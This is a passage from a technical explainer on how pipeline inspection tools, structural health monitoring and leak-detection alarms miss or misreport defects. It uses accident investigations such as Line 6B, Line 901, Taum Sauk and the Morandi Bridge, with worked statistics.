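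Enbridge calculated failure pressures above 796 psi for all six features, so its rules did not require a dig. For the deepest feature, Enbridge asked PII for a refined depth profile, and using that profile kept the feature off the dig list. PII says it does not vouch for the accuracy of such profiles. In 2010 the pipe broke at 486 psi. Much of the difference may be due to growth over five years, since Enbridge's growth model did not include the faster cracking that occurs in a corrosive environment. But NTSB repeated the 2005 calculation with Enbridge's software and assumptions and found that changing any one of several inputs, such as the tolerance, the wall thickness or the allowance for corrosion, would have put the long feature on the dig list.

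Enbridge had an earlier warning in 2007, when its Line 3 broke near Glenavon, Saskatchewan, at a crack that extended 40 percent of the way through the wall. An inspection tool run the year before had measured its depth at between 12.5 and 25 percent. Enbridge then began including tool tolerance in its calculations for Line 3, but it never recalculated the 2005 results for Line 6B.

Later corrosion inspections of the pipe that broke found 67 areas of metal loss in 2007 and 19 in 2009, none severe enough to require a dig under the corrosion rules.

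### Line 901 and the meaning of a tolerance

Plains' Line 901, a foam-insulated pipeline, carried heated crude oil along the coast of Santa Barbara County, California. It ruptured on May 19, 2015, and released about 2,900 barrels, about 500 of which reached the Pacific. Water had seeped under the insulation and corroded the outside of the pipe.

A magnetic flux leakage tool had passed through the line 13 days before the rupture. The vendor, ROSEN, used the tool's data to estimate that corrosion at the rupture site was 47 percent of the wall deep and covered an area of 137 by 138 mm. Metallurgists who examined the broken pipe found a depth of 89 percent and an area of 307 by 188 mm. ROSEN's final report is dated June 4, after the rupture, so Plains had been planning around the previous run, in 2012, which had measured a depth of 45 percent.

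ROSEN stated that 80 percent of its depth readings were accurate to within 10 percent of the wall thickness. An engineer can convert that statement into a standard deviation to judge whether a gap of 42 percentage points could be chance. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, 80 percent of them lie within 1.28 standard deviations of zero, so the standard deviation is 10/1.28, or about 7.8 percent of the wall thickness.

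The gap is then 42/7.8, or 5.4 standard deviations. About one reading in 27 million would be that much too shallow by chance. Corrosion growth in the 13 days between the tool run and the rupture cannot explain the gap either. A consultant hired by PHMSA estimated the line's 99th-percentile corrosion rate at 0.42 mm a year, which would remove less than 0.2 percent of the wall in that time.

That calculation is unfair in that investigators looked at this reading because the pipe had broken there, and the tool had reported 1,768 areas of metal loss, any of which might have been badly wrong. It also assumes that the tool met its specification, which it did not. When the consultant compared the 2015 readings with direct measurements of excavated pipe, only 57 percent were within 10 points. If the errors were normally distributed and centred on zero, that share implies a standard deviation of about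 12.7 points.

| Reading too shallow by more than | Expected among 1,768 readings if σ = 7.8 | Expected among 1,768 readings if σ = 12.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 177 | 380 |
| 20 points | 9 | 101 |
| 30 points | 0.1 | 16 |
| 42 points | 0.00007 | 0.8 |

If the tool had met its specification, the error at the rupture site could not have been ordinary scatter, even with 1,768 chances for such an error to occur. With the tool's actual performance, an error that large somewhere on the line was quite likely. The last row is only a rough guide, because a tolerance covers the middle 80 percent of errors and does not describe the extremes. The first row matters more for routine decisions. Plains added 10 points to every reported depth as a safety allowance, which would leave one defect in ten deeper than assumed even if the tool met its specification.

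There is also evidence of systematic error. Corrosion under insulation leaves its rust in place. On Line 901 the rust was dense, about 14 mm thick next to the rupture, and contained magnetic iron oxides. Some of the magnetic field that would otherwise have leaked out could pass through the rust, making the corrosion look shallower. In laboratory tests, the rust carried at most about 5 percent as much magnetic flux as the steel. By a crude calculation, 14 mm of rust would carry at most as much as 0.7 mm of steel, or 8 percent of the wall, which would explain perhaps a fifth of the gap. The consultant thought the complex shape of the corrosion also contributed.

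Plains' rule for joining boxes ignored those less than 15 percent deep, so the software reported two overlapping clusters at the rupture site. The consultant calculated that including all the boxes would have given a single area of about 198 by 213 mm, much closer to the true area. Most of the other excavated defects on the line were also longer than the tool had reported, which suggests bias rather than random error.

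Two magnetic tools passing over the same magnetic rust can share a bias, so close agreement between their readings does not prove that a defect is stable. The two runs measured the corrosion as 45 percent deep in 2012 and 47 percent deep in 2015. If it had grown at the consultant's fast rate between the runs, it would already have been about 75 percent deep in 2012, and both runs would have understated its depth by about 30 points or more.

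Plains had seen a similar error before. After a 2013 survey of the connecting Line 903, which has the same kind of insulation, it excavated a defect that the vendor had sized at 66 percent deep and found it was 95 percent deep. A Plains representative described this as a "close call". The vendor redrew the box around the signal and got 76 percent, still 19 points too shallow. PHMSA's consultant recommended inspecting Line 901 again with an ultrasonic tool, because magnetic rust does not affect the timing of echoes.

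### Cohasset and Danville: defects missing from the list

The defects that broke Line 6B and Line 901 were on the inspection lists, but the 330 mm fatigue crack that ruptured Enbridge's Line 4 near Cohasset, Minnesota, in July 2002 was not. Inspection tools had run past the crack twice in 1995 and once in 1996. PII re-examined the 1996 data and found that they had not met the criteria its analysts then used for reporting a feature, and that the tool had also had problems. The 1995 data were too poor to show the crack.

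The list of reported defects leaves out signals that fall below the reporting criterion, so an operator reading it cannot tell those places from sound pipe. An image detector's confidence threshold has the same effect.

Enbridge's gas pipeline at Danville, Kentucky, ruptured in 2019 at a *hard spot*, a patch of steel that had become too hard when the pipe was made. Hydrogen can enter such a patch and crack it. In 2011 the vendor NDT Systems & Services had run a tool with two sets of magnetic sensors through the line. One set, in a strong magnetic field, responds only to missing metal. The other, in a weaker field, also responds to hard spots, so analysts find hard spots by comparing the two. They reported 16, the nearest more than 3 km from the later rupture. The line's owner at the time, Spectra, dug up four, repaired one and treated the threat as eliminated.

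The NTSB's *Enbridge Inc. Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2022) recounts that after the accident, the vendor's successor, NDT Global, reanalysed the same 2011 recording and reported 441 hard spots. Nine were on the length of pipe that broke, including two where the fracture began. The company attributed the difference from the original analysis to eight years of improvement in computer hardware and software.

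The second analysis was not reliable either. It predicted two hard spots at the fracture, but when NTSB tested the steel, it found only one, which was significantly harder than predicted. At another place where the analysis predicted a hard spot, there was none. Investigators had only seven direct measurements to compare with the 441 predictions, too few to estimate the accuracy of either analysis.

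NTSB also found that such results depend heavily on the analyst. Software settings such as gain (signal amplification), and even monitor resolution, can greatly change what an analyst finds. The 2011 report did not record the settings or the smallest hard spot the tool could detect, so Spectra had no good way to judge how many hard spots the list might have missed. The same tool had inspected at least 1,320 miles of pipeline.

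Improved analysis can also shorten the list of features that an inspection reports. PII changed its process for identifying cracks in 2008, and the next crack run on Line 6B, in 2011, listed 4,478 features, compared with 7,257 in 2005. Cracks in steel do not disappear on their own, so most of the drop must come from changes in analysis and from repairs. An operator comparing two runs to see whether a pipe is getting worse should therefore have the same software analyse both.

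### Thirteen crack-tool runs compared with direct findings

Kiefner and colleagues studied 13 crack-tool runs, covering 741 miles of pipeline, to see how well the tools had described seam defects. The pipe was *electric resistance welded*, meaning the manufacturer had used an electric current to join the edges of the steel in a lengthwise seam. Nine runs used ultrasonic crack tools, three used tools with a magnetic field around the pipe, and one used an electromagnetic acoustic tool.

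The researchers compared the tools' reports with whatever direct evidence existed. Sometimes this was only a measurement taken with hand-held instruments in an excavation. In other cases, operators had cut out the defect and broken it open, burst a length of pipe, or filled the line with water and raised the pressure until weak points failed.

The team would not say in any of the 13 cases that the inspection gave full confidence in the seam. In three cases, ultrasonic crack tools missed defects larger than their stated detection limits. In one of them, a water pressure test broke the pipe at two defects that the tool had not reported. In a fourth case, a pipeline failed in service two years after its inspection, apparently at a defect large enough for the tool to have detected. The magnetic tools could not reliably find some crack-like defects that would probably have weakened the seam. The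 electromagnetic acoustic tool found some seam defects, but the vendor declined to estimate their depths, and the operator had run it mainly to look for stress corrosion cracking.

In one case, metallurgists examined the defects directly and found that the tool had overstated their depths by up to a factor of two. In three others, the tool's depths were often twice those from hand-held instruments, and in another two the hand-held instruments gave the greater depths. The researchers could not tell which measurement was right in these five cases. They concluded that field measurements, as crews usually make them, are not reliable enough to prove a crack tool's results. A disagreement between a tool and an excavation may therefore come from an error in the excavation measurement.

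The study also reports several burst tests in which the pipe failed at a different pressure than standard formulas predicted, probably because the steel near a seam has a different strength and toughness from the rest of the pipe. A decision based on those formulas could therefore be wrong even if the crack was sized perfectly.

Kiefner and colleagues do not claim that their 13 runs are typical, and the tools are now at least 14 years old. The study did not systematically look for the causes of the errors, which remained unclear for the ultrasonic tools. The researchers still recommend using crack tools because they clearly find some dangerous defects, but with stricter checks of their performance. The results are strong evidence that a tool can fail to report a defect larger than its stated detection limit, but they don't reliably indicate how often current tools do so.

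### Newer tools and trained classifiers

Vendors have since developed tools with denser sensors. In 2025 ROSEN described one for hydrogen pipelines that uses many overlapping electromagnetic transducers. The sound travels only a short distance between them, and the tool produces a high-resolution image of the pipe. This should help analysts to separate neighbouring cracks, a distinction that PII's supervisor got wrong on Line 6B. *A Review of Eddy Current In-Line Inspection Technology for Oil and Gas* (2026) covers another approach, in which a coil induces small currents in the steel and defects disturb them. The currents stay near the surface, so in ordinary steel pipe the method is best suited to damage on the side the coil faces.

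Trained software already does part of the analysts' work at NDT Global and ROSEN. A classifier applies the same criteria to every mile, which would reduce the variation between analysts. It could also be run on old recordings at little cost, as NDT Global's software was at Danville.

How much this would reduce misses depends on the training labels, since a model reproduces errors in them. A model trained on PII's final reports would have learned the supervisor's wrong label for Line 6B as correct. Labels from excavated pipe are better, but Kiefner and colleagues found that crews often measure cracks badly in the field. The most dependable labels therefore come from defects cut out and broken open, but these labels are expensive and scarce.

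The examples also need to include the conditions that caused errors in earlier software. A model that learns corrosion depth only from clean, machined defects cannot learn that magnetic rust can hide part of the signal, and it could repeat the error made on Line 901 with high confidence. An operator can ask the vendor how many excavated defects of the relevant type the software has been tested on, and how many of those it missed.

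Better classification would not prevent every error, either. After the analysts had finished, Enbridge's engineers took the wrong wall thickness from PII's report and left the tolerance out of their own calculation.

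## Monitoring structures with permanent sensors and satellites

A drone survey or an in-line tool records a structure's condition on one day. *Structural health monitoring* tracks it continuously with permanent sensors that measure quantities such as vibration, tilt, strain or water level. Radar satellites also monitor structures, passing over the same bridge every few days or weeks. Both methods can reveal a change between inspections, but only if it can be distinguished from the normal effects of weather and traffic on a healthy structure.

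### From a baseline to an alarm

Few of these sensors measure damage itself. Engineers first record how the structure behaves while they believe it is sound, which gives a *baseline*. They use the baseline to fit a model of normal variation, which predicts each reading from conditions such as temperature. Then they choose a threshold, and the system raises an alarm when a reading strays too far from its prediction:

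|*y* − *ŷ*(*T*)| > *ks*

Here *y* is the reading, *ŷ*(*T*) is the prediction at temperature *T*, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences during the baseline period, and *k* sets how large a difference must be to count.

With an alarm threshold that 99.5 percent of healthy readings stay within, a sensor that reports every hour produces about 44 false alarms a year, or 0.5 percent of its 8,760 readings. Raising the threshold removes some of these false alarms but also hides smaller damage. If the structure was already damaged when the baseline readings began, the model treats that damage as normal.

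Monitoring can fail because a sensor gives a wrong reading. It can also fail when the sensor is accurate, either because the weather has changed the structure's behaviour or because the damage does not affect the quantity being measured. In the latter case, the readings look normal until the structure fails.

### The loose instruments at Taum Sauk

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri stores energy by pumping water up to a mountaintop reservoir and letting it run back through turbines. The upper reservoir had no spillway, so it relied on instruments and operators to stop the pumps before it overflowed. On December 14, 2005, the pumps overfilled it. Water poured over the wall and washed away the rock beneath, opening a breach about 200 m wide, and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. Courthouse News reported that the flood destroyed a house in the state park below and injured a family of five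 but killed nobody.

In its *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses the plant, traced the failure to changes made a year earlier. In 2004 the owner, the electricity company AmerenUE, covered the inside of the reservoir with a plastic liner to stop leaks and replaced the level instruments at the same time. The old instruments had been bolted to the concrete, but bolts would have pierced the liner, so workers put the new ones in plastic pipes and tied the pipes to two steel cables anchored only at the top and bottom of the slope.

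Three pressure sensors lay near the bottom of the reservoir, 1,500 feet above sea level. Software converted the pressure into a water depth *d* and reported the level as 1,500 + *d*. If a sensor rises by *h*, there is *h* less water above it, so the reported level is too low by *h*.

The flow from the pumps probably loosened the fastenings, and the pipes bowed sideways. The sensor cables hung from a fixed point on the wall, so the bend pulled the sensors up the slope. In one of the shapes FERC tested, the pipe bows 16 feet sideways over a straight distance of 113.5 feet, which takes up an extra 5.9 feet of cable. The slope rises 0.61 feet for each foot along it, so the sensors rise 3.6 feet (1.1 m). All the sensors were in the same pipe, so averaging their readings did not remove the error.

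At 5:15 on the morning of the breach, an operator stopped the last pump as planned. The reported water level was 1,593.7 feet, just short of the automatic stop at 1,594. FERC's independent panel put the true level at about 1,597.7 feet, above the lowest part of the wall at 1,597.0 feet (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006, *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*).

### Why the backup probes did not stop the pumps

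Two backup probes hung near the top of the wall. Each completed an electrical circuit when water touched it, and at first either could stop the pumps. On November 30, 2004, two weeks after the reservoir returned to service, the lower probe stopped a pump at a reported level of 1,595 feet. To prevent such interruptions, a contractor changed the program the next day so that a probe had to stay wet for 60 seconds before it could stop the pumps. In February 2005 he changed it again so that both probes had to be wet. He told investigators that he had probably done this to match the low-water probes, which had also caused unwanted stops.

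Someone also raised the probes. Hendron and colleagues found no record of who did it, when or why. According to the Southeast Missourian, the state utility commission later concluded that the plant's manager and the contractor had moved them a year before the collapse. The contractor had told FERC that he changed only the programs.

By September 2005 the probes hung 7 and 4 inches below the top of the wall beside them. But the wall had settled unevenly since 1963, and 33 of its panels were lower than the upper probe.

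| | Height relative to the lowest part of the wall |
|---|---|
| Water level that the sensors reported | −101 cm |
| Automatic stop for the last pump | −91 cm |
| Backup probes in November 2004 | −30 cm and −24 cm |
| Lower backup probe in December 2005 | +12 cm |
| Upper backup probe in December 2005 | +21 cm |
| True water level, as FERC estimated it | +19 to +25 cm |

Water probably reached the lower probe but not the upper one, so the program did nothing. The lower probe could not sound an alarm. FERC calculated that if either probe could have stopped the pump after ten seconds, at least 9 cm less water would have gone over the wall. Water would still have flowed over the lowest panel, so the height of the probes contributed more to the overflow than the program did. The 60-second delay mattered least, since one pump raised the level by only about 2 cm a minute.

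### The warnings before the breach

The plant had also unintentionally lost a foot of safety margin. The old level gauge had sunk about a foot along with the wall, so when it read 1,596 feet, the true level was 1,595. AmerenUE marked the correct levels on the new liner but kept 1,596 as the normal full mark, and so began filling the reservoir a foot higher. This left only a foot of wall above the water at the wall's lowest point, and readings from the pressure sensors varied by up to 0.58 feet even with the pipes in place.

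On September 25, 2005, waves driven by the remnants of Hurricane Rita broke over the wall and cut gullies up to a foot deep. Neither backup probe responded. Two days later, in calm weather, staff climbed onto a vehicle and found the water four inches from the top of the wall, while the instruments showed a water level of 1,596 feet. They took one sensor out of the average because it disagreed with the other two by a foot, and they added 0.4 feet to the result.

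In early October, AmerenUE found the pipes bent and realized that the readings were too low. It lowered the automatic stop by 2 feet, which would have been enough if the error had stayed the same. But the pipes were still loose, and the error grew to about 4 feet. AmerenUE had the repair materials by late November but could not schedule a diver and a period of low water, so it put the work off until spring. Meanwhile, staff checked the level by eye once a week. An internal email of October 7 pointed out that the lower probe should have responded on September 27, but nobody lowered it. The state commission's staff called the breach "entirely avoidable", according to Water Power Magazine.

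The plant had already recorded data that would have exposed the error. A pressure gauge at the power station gives the reservoir's level when the water in the tunnel is still. On the morning of December 13, it read 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir sensors, and the difference was the same after the level had dropped 10 feet. The gauge and the sensors had agreed closely the previous winter.

That night both pumps were running when the reported level fell 1.5 feet in one minute. Over the next 20 minutes or so it rose roughly a foot, when it should have risen about 3 feet. The control system calculated the rate of rise but had no alarm for an implausible value. All but one of the operators interviewed said they had never seen unusual readings on their displays.

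### Temperature and the Z24 bridge

On the Z24 highway bridge in Switzerland, researchers studied what happens when the sensors are right but the weather changes. They measured the bridge's *natural frequencies*, the rates at which it vibrates by itself after traffic or wind disturbs it. For a simple structure with stiffness *k* and mass *m*, the natural frequency is

*f* = (1/2π)√(*k*/*m*)

Damage that reduces a structure's stiffness lowers its natural frequency. Frequency is proportional to the square root of stiffness, so a 7 percent fall in frequency corresponds to a 13.5 percent loss of stiffness (0.93² = 0.865).

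Z24 was a structurally sound concrete bridge with a main span of 30 m and two side spans of 14 m. The authorities demolished it at the end of 1998 because a new railway needed a longer side span. *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge* describes how researchers deliberately damaged it in fifteen progressive tests before the demolition. They had already monitored it for almost a year, which gave them a baseline.

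The air temperature ranged from −9 to 36 °C during the monitoring. *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) reports that temperature changed the natural frequencies by about 30 percent, while the damage changed them by about 7 percent. A frequency of 4 Hz could therefore shift by 1.2 Hz with the seasons but drop by only 0.28 Hz because of the damage. A fixed threshold wide enough to avoid false alarms all year would miss the damage. The usual explanation for the large shifts in frost is that the asphalt on the deck stiffens and helps the concrete carry load.

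Peeters and De Roeck (2001) fitted models of each frequency against temperature, using data from the undamaged bridge, and calculated a confidence interval around the predictions. A frequency outside the interval probably had some cause other than temperature, such as damage. The predictions are reliable only for the range of weather in the baseline data, so a model fitted to a mild year would be unreliable in a hard frost. *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* (2022) warns that the relationship between temperature and frequency is often nonlinear below freezing, and that neglecting temperature can lead owners to worse maintenance decisions.

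Another method, *cointegration*, needs no temperature measurements. It combines several frequencies so that the temperature effect they share cancels. If one frequency falls by 0.01 Hz per degree and another by 0.02 Hz, then twice the first minus the second stays constant at any temperature. Damage that changes the two frequencies in a different proportion changes this combination. *A topological analysis of cointegrated data* (Gowdridge, Cross and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the first four frequencies of the Z24 bridge. The second frequency varies nonlinearly with temperature, so fixed weights that cancel the effect in summer may not cancel it in freezing weather.

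### Damage that leaves no trace

Removing the effect of temperature from the data can also remove the effect of damage. In the cointegration example, damage that lowered the second frequency by exactly twice as much as the first would cancel out just as temperature does, and the system would raise no alarm.

Some damage hardly changes a structure's natural frequencies. When a simple beam vibrates in its second mode, its two halves move in opposite directions and the middle does not bend, so a crack there barely affects that frequency. Frequencies also depend on stiffness, so they may barely change when a structure loses the strength that keeps it safe. For example, steel cables inside a concrete beam can corrode for years while still squeezing the concrete enough to keep its cracks closed. The beam stays almost as stiff as before but loses much of its reserve strength. Detecting this kind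 of damage requires a different measurement, such as an inspection of the steel itself, rather than more vibration sensors.

### The satellite dispute over the Morandi Bridge

The Morandi Bridge in Genoa collapsed on August 14, 2018, and killed 43 people. Radar satellites had been recording the bridge for years, and researchers disagree about whether the images showed warning signs.

A radar satellite sends out a wave and records the *phase* of the echo, which is the point in its cycle at which the wave returns. If the target moves a distance *D* towards or away from the satellite between two passes, the wave's round trip changes by 2*D* and the phase changes by Δφ. The movement is therefore

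*D* = λΔφ/4π

where λ is the wavelength. The Italian COSMO-SkyMed satellites use a wavelength of about 31 mm, so a movement of 15.5 mm shifts the phase by one full cycle.

Satellite radar interferometry can detect movements of millimetres, but the phase it measures repeats. A movement of 15.5 mm looks the same as no movement, so software has to work out the number of whole cycles from neighbouring points and dates. A wrong guess creates a false jump of 15.5 mm. Changes in the air's moisture also shift the phase, as does an error in the assumed height of the target. Bridges also move with temperature, and a concrete deck 100 m long grows by about 20 mm when it warms by 20 °C. The satellite records only the part of any movement that lies along its line of sight.

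In *Pre-Collapse Space Geodetic Observations of Critical Infrastructure*, Milillo, Giardina and colleagues (2019) used images from the COSMO-SkyMed and Sentinel-1 satellites, along with older European data, to track points that reflect radar steadily. They reported that the deck next to the pier that collapsed had moved increasingly since 2015, and that several points near its cables moved more between March 2017 and the collapse.

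Lanari, Reale and colleagues (2020) reprocessed COSMO-SkyMed images with two other methods and published the results as a comment on that paper. One method compares pairs of images taken from nearly the same position in orbit, which reduces errors due to height. The other combines many images to separate echoes from different heights that fall in the same pixel, a common problem where a deck stands high above the ground. Both methods gave more usable points on the bridge than the first analysis, and neither showed the large movements. Milillo and colleagues published a reply defending their work.

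The reanalysis is the stronger evidence because it had more points and its two methods agreed. But both methods used the same kind of images, so both would miss any movement that doesn't show up in them. The first analysis is also open to hindsight bias, because its researchers knew which pier had failed, and some of the many noisy points on a bridge will drift by chance. Repeated ground surveys of the same points would be a better test than further analysis of the images.

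In December 2020, experts working for the court in Genoa attributed the collapse to corrosion of the steel cables at the top of one of the bridge's stays. The cables were encased in concrete, which would have kept the stay stiff as the steel corroded. The deck may therefore have moved very little before it fell, and better processing might not have produced a warning.

### False alarms and sensor faults on real bridges

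Much of the recent work on false alarms uses KW51, a 115 m steel railway arch bridge near Leuven, Belgium. Researchers tracked 14 of its natural frequencies from October 2018 to January 2020, before and after a retrofit in the summer of 2019. If the 14 frequencies varied independently and each had its own 99.5 percent threshold, at least one would be outside its limits in about 7 percent of hours on a healthy bridge. Monitoring programs therefore usually combine the frequencies into a single number, the *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how they normally vary together.

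For two frequencies, let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be their differences from the predicted values, in standard deviations, and let ρ be their correlation. The squared distance is

*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²)/(1 − ρ²)

If ρ is 0.9 and both frequencies are 2 standard deviations above their means, *D*² is 4.2. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, *D*² is 80, because two frequencies that normally rise and fall together have moved in opposite directions. The 99 percent threshold for two frequencies is 9.2, so only the second case raises an alarm.

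*Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) shows that the correlations between the natural frequencies of the KW51 railway bridge change with temperature and humidity. Suppose the correlation ρ between two frequencies falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in frost, and one frequency is 1.5 standard deviations high while the other is 0.5 low. With the correct ρ, the squared Mahalanobis distance *D*² is 3.2, which is ordinary. A program that still uses 0.9 gets 20 and raises a false alarm. Simpler methods correct only the predicted frequencies, which does not prevent this error.

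*Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring through Conditional Covariances* (2026) recalculated the correlations for each reading, giving more weight to baseline readings from similar weather. Standard methods had produced many more false alarms in the cold, and the new method removed most of them. The paper also tested several trained models for predicting the frequencies. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a lower threshold and still produced a small cluster of false alarms in late January 2019. A neural network may produce fewer false alarms, but it flagged fewer readings after the retrofit.

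The retrofit is also an imperfect substitute for damage. Detecting it shows that the method can detect a change in the bridge, but a retrofit may change the frequencies more than a growing crack would, or in a different pattern. Weighting by similar weather also works poorly in weather that the baseline hardly contains, such as combined heat and high humidity, which is rare in Belgium.

The frequencies that a monitoring program relies on can also go missing. *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026) notes that substantial parts of the KW51 frequency record are missing because some modes did not vibrate strongly enough for the software to identify them. On a highway overpass monitored with an optical fibre, one mode disappeared when the season changed. *Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025) attributes this to the deck expanding in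 the heat, which changed how its ends press against the abutments. A program could mistake such a gap for damage or a broken sensor. If it simply skips missing values, it will also miss damage that makes a mode disappear.

Few bridges provide data in which both the damage and the sensor faults are known. A German project is producing such data on a 45 m research bridge called openLAB. According to *Monitoring Data of the openLAB Research Bridge*, the plan was to record a year of normal behaviour and then load the bridge until it was severely damaged, while also damaging or manipulating some of the duplicate sensors. Developers could use the data to test whether their software can distinguish sensor faults from structural damage.

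## Detecting pipeline leaks and answering alarms

Pipelines also have permanent sensors, but a leak alarm needs a much faster response than a change in a bridge's vibration. Oil may be escaping while the *controller*, who runs the line from a control room, decides whether to believe the alarm. A *supervisory control and data acquisition* (SCADA) system sends pressure and flow readings and alarms to the control room and lets the controller start pumps and close valves. Most leak detection software works by doing calculations on these readings.

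### Comparing the oil that enters with the oil that leaves

The most direct calculation is a *volume balance*. Flow meters at each end of the line measure how much oil enters and leaves over some period, and the software calculates the imbalance:

*D* = *V*ᵢₙ − *V*ₒᵤₜ − Δ*P*

*V*ᵢₙ and *V*ₒᵤₜ are the volumes that entered and left, and Δ*P* is the change in *line pack*, the amount of oil stored in the pipe. Line pack changes because oil compresses slightly under pressure and shrinks as it cools. Measurement errors keep *D* from being exactly zero even on a line without leaks, so the software raises an alarm only when *D* passes a threshold.

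On a line that carries 100,000 barrels a day, software with an alarm threshold of 1 percent can miss a leak of 1,000 barrels (42,000 gallons) a day. In 20 days, such a leak would release about as much as the 843,000 gallons that escaped from Line 6B in Michigan, and the software might never raise an alarm.

Measurement errors limit how far an operator can lower the threshold. Suppose the software's estimate of line pack can be wrong by *U* = 50 barrels, and the two meters disagree by *b* = 0.5 percent of the flow *Q*. Over a period *T*, a leak of *q* barrels a day removes *qT* barrels. It stands out from the errors only if *qT* is greater than *U* + *bQT*, so the smallest leak that the software can detect is

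*q* = *U*/*T* + *bQ*

| Period compared | Smallest detectable leak, as a share of flow | Oil lost by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 14.9% | 52 barrels |
| 1 hour | 1.7% | 71 barrels |
| 24 hours | 0.55% | 550 barrels |

Comparing meter readings over a longer period reveals smaller leaks, but only after more oil has escaped. No period is long enough to reveal a leak below 0.5 percent of the flow, because the meters disagree by a bias that grows in proportion to the volume of oil measured. If an operator lowered the alarm thresholds, ordinary measurement errors would set off alarms on a pipeline with no leak.

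Many systems therefore use several periods at once. Enbridge's software on Line 6B had separate alarms for 5 minutes, 20 minutes and 2 hours.

The errors are largest when the flow is changing. After a pump starts, oil takes minutes to begin leaving the far end, and line pack shifts all along the pipe. In *PHMSA LDS Project Webinar*, a presentation of a study for the federal regulator, Shaw and Phillips (2012) warn that these effects can cause many false alarms, especially on gas lines, because gas compresses far more than oil.

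### Pressure readings and sensors outside the pipe

A rupture also makes the pressure drop suddenly. The drop travels both ways along the pipe at the speed of sound in the oil, roughly 1 km per second. If sensors at the two ends are a distance *L* apart and record the drop at times *t*₁ and *t*₂, the distance from the first sensor to the leak is

*x* = (*L* + *c*(*t*₁ − *t*₂))/2

where *c* is the speed of sound. On a 28 km line, a drop that arrives after 10 seconds at one end and 18 seconds at the other came from a point 10 km from the first. The method is fast, but a leak that opens gradually produces no sharp drop to time.

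All the operators Shaw and Phillips contacted said that monitoring pressures and flows was the most widely used way to detect leaks. They acknowledged that it works only for large ruptures, and not always. Nearly all the operators of liquid pipelines also ran a volume balance, but none had installed extra meters purely to detect smaller leaks.

Sensors outside the pipe can be much more sensitive. Some detect the noise of escaping fluid, some are optical fibres that respond to temperature or strain, and others detect hydrocarbons directly. Shaw and Phillips cite tests from 1988 in which hydrocarbon sensors detected a quarter-inch layer of oil on water, nearly always within a minute. These sensors are largely unaffected by changes in flow. But a sensor has to be near the leak, and a poorly installed one can perform orders of magnitude worse than its laboratory specification. In 2012 the operators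 who used external sensors still described them as pilots or experiments.

### Line 6B: a rupture explained as a bubble

Line 6B ruptured at 5:58 p.m. on July 25, 2010, at a crack that Enbridge had left unrepaired after its 2005 inspection. The controller was in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Alarms for low and invalid pressure appeared almost at once, and within about five minutes the volume balance software raised its alarm for the largest leaks.

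NTSB recounts that an analyst responsible for the software blamed the alarm on *column separation*, a bubble of vapour that can form where the pressure in a pipe is low. Such a bubble upsets a volume balance because incoming oil fills it instead of pushing oil out at the far end. The alarm then cleared by itself, which reassured the staff, but it cleared only because the oil had stopped flowing. The pressure at the Marshall pump station, just upstream of the break, stayed at zero through the night.

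At 4:04 a.m. the next shift restarted the line, and the leak alarm returned within eight minutes. Enbridge's procedures required controllers to shut down if they could not clear a column separation within 10 minutes. Instead, a shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the pipe and estimated that 20 minutes would be enough. The controller pumped for about an hour. He told a colleague at the receiving terminal that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking". Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal had received only 71,000 gallons since the restart.

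The missing volume, about 325,000 gallons, did not rule out a bubble, because it would fill only about 1.7 miles of empty 30-inch pipe on a line 293 miles long. But a bubble shrinks as oil fills the pipe, and the pressure should then recover. After an hour, three times as long as the shift lead had estimated, the pressure downstream of Marshall had never risen above 3 psi. This contradicted the column separation theory, but the staff kept it.

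The analyst told the on-call supervisor by phone that the alarm was "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. The supervisor advised trying again. Controllers pumped for another half hour from 7:20 a.m., with the same result. Later that morning, after a controller on the third shift noticed the previous evening's pressure drop, a shift lead asked the regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager thought it unnecessary, partly because nobody had phoned to report oil.

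Since 9:25 the previous evening, residents had been reporting a smell to the local emergency line but not to Enbridge, and firefighters had searched for the source without finding it. A gas utility worker called Enbridge's control room at 11:17 a.m., more than 17 hours after the rupture, and staff began closing valves within minutes.

The pipe ruptured while the line was being stopped. The two restarts that followed pumped about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, or 81 percent of the spill. Without them, the release would have been roughly 160,000 gallons.

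### San Pedro Bay: eight alarms and a wrong location

The San Pedro Bay Pipeline carried crude oil 17 miles from Platform Elly, off the coast of southern California, to a pump station in Long Beach. In January 2021 two container ships dragged their anchors across it in a storm. Nobody told the operator, Beta Offshore, and cracks grew in the damaged steel until the pipe leaked on October 1.

The first leak alarm came at 4:10 p.m. According to NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024), Beta's procedure directed controllers, in bold red letters, to shut down the pipeline if the leak detection system indicated a leak. It then required them to isolate the line by closing valves at three locations. The controllers left a pump running for an hour, stopped it, and restarted it half an hour later. By 6:04 the next morning they had received eight leak alarms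 and stopped and restarted the line seven times before stopping it for good. A patrol boat found the oil at 8:09 a.m. About 588 barrels had leaked, and NTSB put the damage, including the clean-up, at $160 million.

The controllers had reasons to doubt the alarms. A tank that separates water from the oil had failed that afternoon and sent up to 100 times the normal amount of water into the line. The crew finished repairing it about ten minutes before the first alarm, so they assumed the water had upset the system. They had also received repeated alarms for lost communication with the shore, including six within two hours. The nightshift controller had seen false leak alarms on the line before. The dayshift controller told investigators that he took the first leak alarm for another loss of communication, because "it happens to us all the time". NTSB found no correlation in the records between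 the communication alarms and the leak alarms.

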